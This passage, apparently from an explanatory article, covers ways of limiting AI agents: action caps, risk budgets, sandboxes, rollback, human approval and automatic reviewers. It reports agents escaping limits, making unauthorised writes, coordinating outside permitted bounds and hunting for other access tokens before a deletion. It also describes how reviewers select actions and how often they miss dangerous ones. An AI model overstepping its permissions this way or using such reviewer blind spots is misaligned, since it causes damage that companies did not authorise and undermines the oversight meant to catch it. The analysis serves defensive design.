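Teaching the agent to give up would also help. If it stopped safely on 5% of attempts at the impossible task, then even without a cap, its chance of escaping would fall from 9.1% to 2.0%.

The probabilities may not stay constant. Bouke points out that an agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently, so rates measured under one cap may not apply under another. Some evidence suggests that agents are more dangerous on tasks they fail to solve. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated with one another outside their permitted limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Longer runs may explain some of that gap.

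### Scripts and parallel agents

An agent capped at 100 tool calls can still delete 4,000 customer records with one script. A company can prevent this by setting the limit in the database, where it applies however the agent sends its commands. For example, the database could block any session from deleting more than 100 rows.

A cap on each agent is also less effective when many agents run. In the solvable-task example, an agent with 14 attempts has a 0.96% chance of escaping. If 100 such agents work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 62%.

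Financial limits have the same problem. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with limits on how often it could order and how much it could spend per order ($50,000). The company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order was within the limits, but the company's total exposure exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, the exposure was 48 times that amount. In a variant, an attacker moved $1.5 million past the same limits by splitting it into small orders.

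Mohammadi also tried stopping all the agents once their combined losses reached the limit. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when the system detected losses immediately, but reached 2.2 times the limit when detection was delayed by the length of the buying rush, because the agents had already placed orders that nobody could undo.

### When a cap stops a job halfway

Stopping an agent partway can leave its work in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is archiving 4,000 old customers by copying each record to another table and then deleting the original, and a cap stops it after 3,001 actions. It has moved 1,500 records, left one in both tables, and not touched the other 2,499. If the agent had emailed all 4,000 customers beforehand to say their accounts were closed, most of those emails would now be wrong.

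Within a single database, a transaction solves this problem by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the cap interrupts the agent, the database discards the unfinished group. A transaction can't recall the emails, however. For work that spans several systems, it is safer to pause the agent and ask a person whether to continue, or to reserve some actions for cleaning up. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, proposes separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. When one runs out, the agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its work.

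A low cap can also favour a careless agent. In the earlier example, the hasty agent deleted the customers on its fifth action and the careful one on its 25th. A cap of ten actions would have stopped only the careful agent.

Evaluations provide little information about how a cap on actions affects unfinished work. Bouke reviewed 102 agent safety evaluations and found that 79 recorded running out of budget as an ordinary failure. A company reading those results can't tell whether an agent stopped because it recognised the task was impossible or because the test cut it off partway through a change.

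### Limits on kind

The simplest way to limit the kinds of action an agent can take is to restrict its permissions. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a customer record, however many commands it sends. In 20 of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke reviewed, the environment allowed an action outside the agent's limits to take effect. Tighter permissions could have prevented many of these incidents, though actions that take effect are probably more likely to be reported than those that are blocked.

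A sandbox goes further by isolating the agent from everything it doesn't need. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet or the host computer breaks the isolation. A wrongly configured sandbox can also fail to isolate the agent, as happened in the evaluations that reached real companies by mistake.

Rollback lets an agent act and then undoes its mistakes. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves the state before every action. A language model periodically checks whether the agent has gone wrong and, if so, picks the latest saved state without the problem. The agent resumes from there with notes on what failed. The method raised average task success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points, but the researchers didn't measure how much damage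 the agents did. It also works only where the system can restore the environment.

### The cost of approving every step

If a person had to approve every action and each approval took ten seconds, the careful agent's 25 actions would take about four minutes of that person's time, and 4,000 separate deletions would take 11 hours.

People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on coding tasks, and partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

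The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

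### How automatic reviewers choose what to check

Claude Code's automatic mode decides which actions to review mainly by what they can change. It allows read-only tools and anything the user has specifically permitted without review. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. It reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the creation of other agents.

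The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It treats a chain of commands as one action and examines the contents of any script the agent wrote, so bundling deletions should not hide them. It also blocks an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did before the deletion.

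Each review has two stages. A quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower check of the blocked calls reduces this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

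BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment that found a much higher miss rate. Its 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how many items a request covered and how risky the setting was. Automatic mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The miss rate was 70.3% even among the kinds of action that go to the reviewer. Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since its first tests, and the outside experiment used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is still a good reason for companies to test a reviewer on their own work.

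Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, now has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They don't publish a miss rate, so these figures measure how convenient the reviewer is but not how safe it is.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

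### Asking first and listing changes first

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two simple policies on 115 of its office tasks, including all 45 ambiguous ones. Under the confirmation policy, the agent had to ask before making a change visible outside the office or changing an item the user had not named. Under the preview policy, it had to list all its intended changes before making them.

| Model | Policy | Runs with unauthorised writes | Visible outside | Goal met |
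|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18.3% | 12.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Confirmation | 5.2% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preview | 13.0% | 6.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25.2% | 15.7% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Confirmation | 12.2% | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preview | 20.0% | 9.6% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24.3% | 14.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Confirmation | 7.0% | 1.7% | 84.3% |
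| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Preview | 13.0% | 7.0% | 95.7% |

Confirmation cut the share of runs with unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% and lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Previews lowered goal completion by only 2 to 7 points, but their reduction in unauthorised writes was statistically significant for just one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Confirmation left 15 to 19 more of the 70 tasks with clear instructions unfinished, or 21% to 27%. The overall figures understate this effect because the benchmark counts the goal as met on every ambiguous task. But nobody answered the agents' questions, and in an office many of the unfinished tasks would need only a quick "yes".

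The researchers changed only the agents' instructions, so agents could still ignore the policy. Software that holds external emails until a person approves them would work even if an agent ignored its instructions. But the software would still need a way to recognise that an agent had picked the wrong customer.

### A budget for risk

A risk budget combines limits on quantity and kind by charging each action its expected harm, $p_i d_i$ (the probability of harm times the average damage). The agent may act without approval as long as

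$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,d_i \le B$$

where $B$ is the budget for the job. If the next action would exceed the budget, the agent has to find a safer method or ask a person.

Here are some possible charges for the job of deleting 4,000 old customers, with invented figures:

| Action | Chance of harm | Damage | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database read | 0.00001% | $100,000 | $0.01 |
| Making and testing a backup | 0.01% | $10,000 | $1 |
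| Deletion after careful checks, no backup | 0.2% | $100,000 | $200 |
| Deletion after careful checks, with a backup | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2 |
| Hasty deletion, with a backup | 2% | $1,000 | $20 |
| Emailing the 4,000 customers | 1% | $20,000 | $200 |

If the budget is $10, an agent that does 24 reads, makes a backup and then deletes the customers spends $3.24, so it can finish without asking for approval. It could do another 600 reads and stay within budget. The hasty agent would need approval even if it made a backup, and any agent would need it to send the emails.

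The budget can also favour a method with more actions. Suppose the agent deletes the customer records one at a time without a backup, with a 0.1% chance of choosing the wrong record each time. If the database's 50,000 records are worth $100,000, each is worth $2. One deletion then costs a fifth of a cent, and all 4,000 cost $8, whether the agent sends them separately or in a script. The single command without a backup costs $200. The $8 estimate is too low, however, if the agent has misunderstood which customers are old.

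Because the charges are averages, an action with a tiny chance of bankrupting the company can carry a low charge. The company should require approval for such an action whatever its charge.

### Who has tested risk budgets

Mohammadi gave the simulated purchasing agents a shared budget, and each order reduced it by the loss likely to remain after any refund or resale. The company lost a quarter of an order's value on average, but the deduction was 52% of the value, which was enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. Exposure stayed within the company's limit in every run, even with 1,000 agents. The attacker who split up the $1.5 million could now move only $459,000, however small the pieces.

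The budget let ordinary orders through before the rush but only 14% of them during it. Once the agents had spent the budget, later orders waited until it renewed. The results also depended heavily on the charges. With charges at half their correct level, exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the price alert also cut recovery from 75% to 25% of an order's value, exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the budget still appeared safe. Charges that are too high are easier to notice because the agents stop getting work done.

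Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, tested a budget on real language models. Before each step, their system samples several possible outputs, scores the risk of each using fixed rules and a language model, and gives the most weight to the worst. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another, ending the job after several failures. In tests with malicious instructions in the user's prompt, the average success rate of attacks on four models fell from 76.9% to 45.2%, with no loss in ordinary performance. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 48.4% of the time under the full system, 77.8% when it used average risk instead, and 81.3% without the shared budget. These tests measured resistance to attackers, so the method might do better or worse against an agent's own mistakes.

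An agent's budget also has to cover any sub-agents it starts. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so an agent that has used 60% of its budget can pass on at most the remaining 40%. If it starts five sub-agents at once, they also need a shared account, or each could spend the full 40%. Mohammadi's system checks every charge against the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the whole company.

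The hardest part of charging for an action's expected harm is estimating the probability of harm. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, uses hand-set scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80 for tools at different permission levels. Such scores can rank actions, but a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of calls to a tool do harm, so multiplying it by a loss in dollars would give a meaningless charge.

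A company could start by estimating the agent's error rate from its own tests. By the rule of three, 300 practice deletions without a mistake still allow an error rate of up to 1%. A cautious charge per deletion would then be $1,000 without a backup or $10 with one. Lowering that limit to the 0.2% in the example would take about 1,500 deletions without a mistake. The company can estimate the damage from what past repairs cost and from whether its staff have successfully restored a backup. Mohammadi suggests setting high initial charges, comparing them with the losses that actually occur, and taking prices only from trusted records. An agent that could set its own prices could set them too low.

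### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance on agents focuses on the consequences of their actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the latest version of its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in May 2026. The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks that this oversight still works. It lists the number of steps in a task among the things that make errors more likely, but ties the need for approval to the stakes. For OpenClaw, it advises enforcing approval through the system where possible, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt.

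IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

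Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance the same month, according to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*. TechInformed reports that the agencies call for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. The system should hold an agent's request to delete logs, for example, until a person has reviewed it.

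In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked the public for information about securing AI agents, but this request doesn't impose any limits on agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, was among those that replied.

None of these approval requirements depends on how many actions an agent has taken. A general legal cap on actions would be hard to write because the same work can count as one script or 4,000 tool calls.

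In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) suggest that regulators instead limit how strongly an agent sticks to its preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They propose measuring these traits from a model's internal activity and setting stricter limits for sensitive uses, but they have not yet tested the method. Lower persistence might have helped in the incidents where an agent worked around an obstacle, but it would not stop an obedient agent that misunderstands a request from deleting the wrong table.
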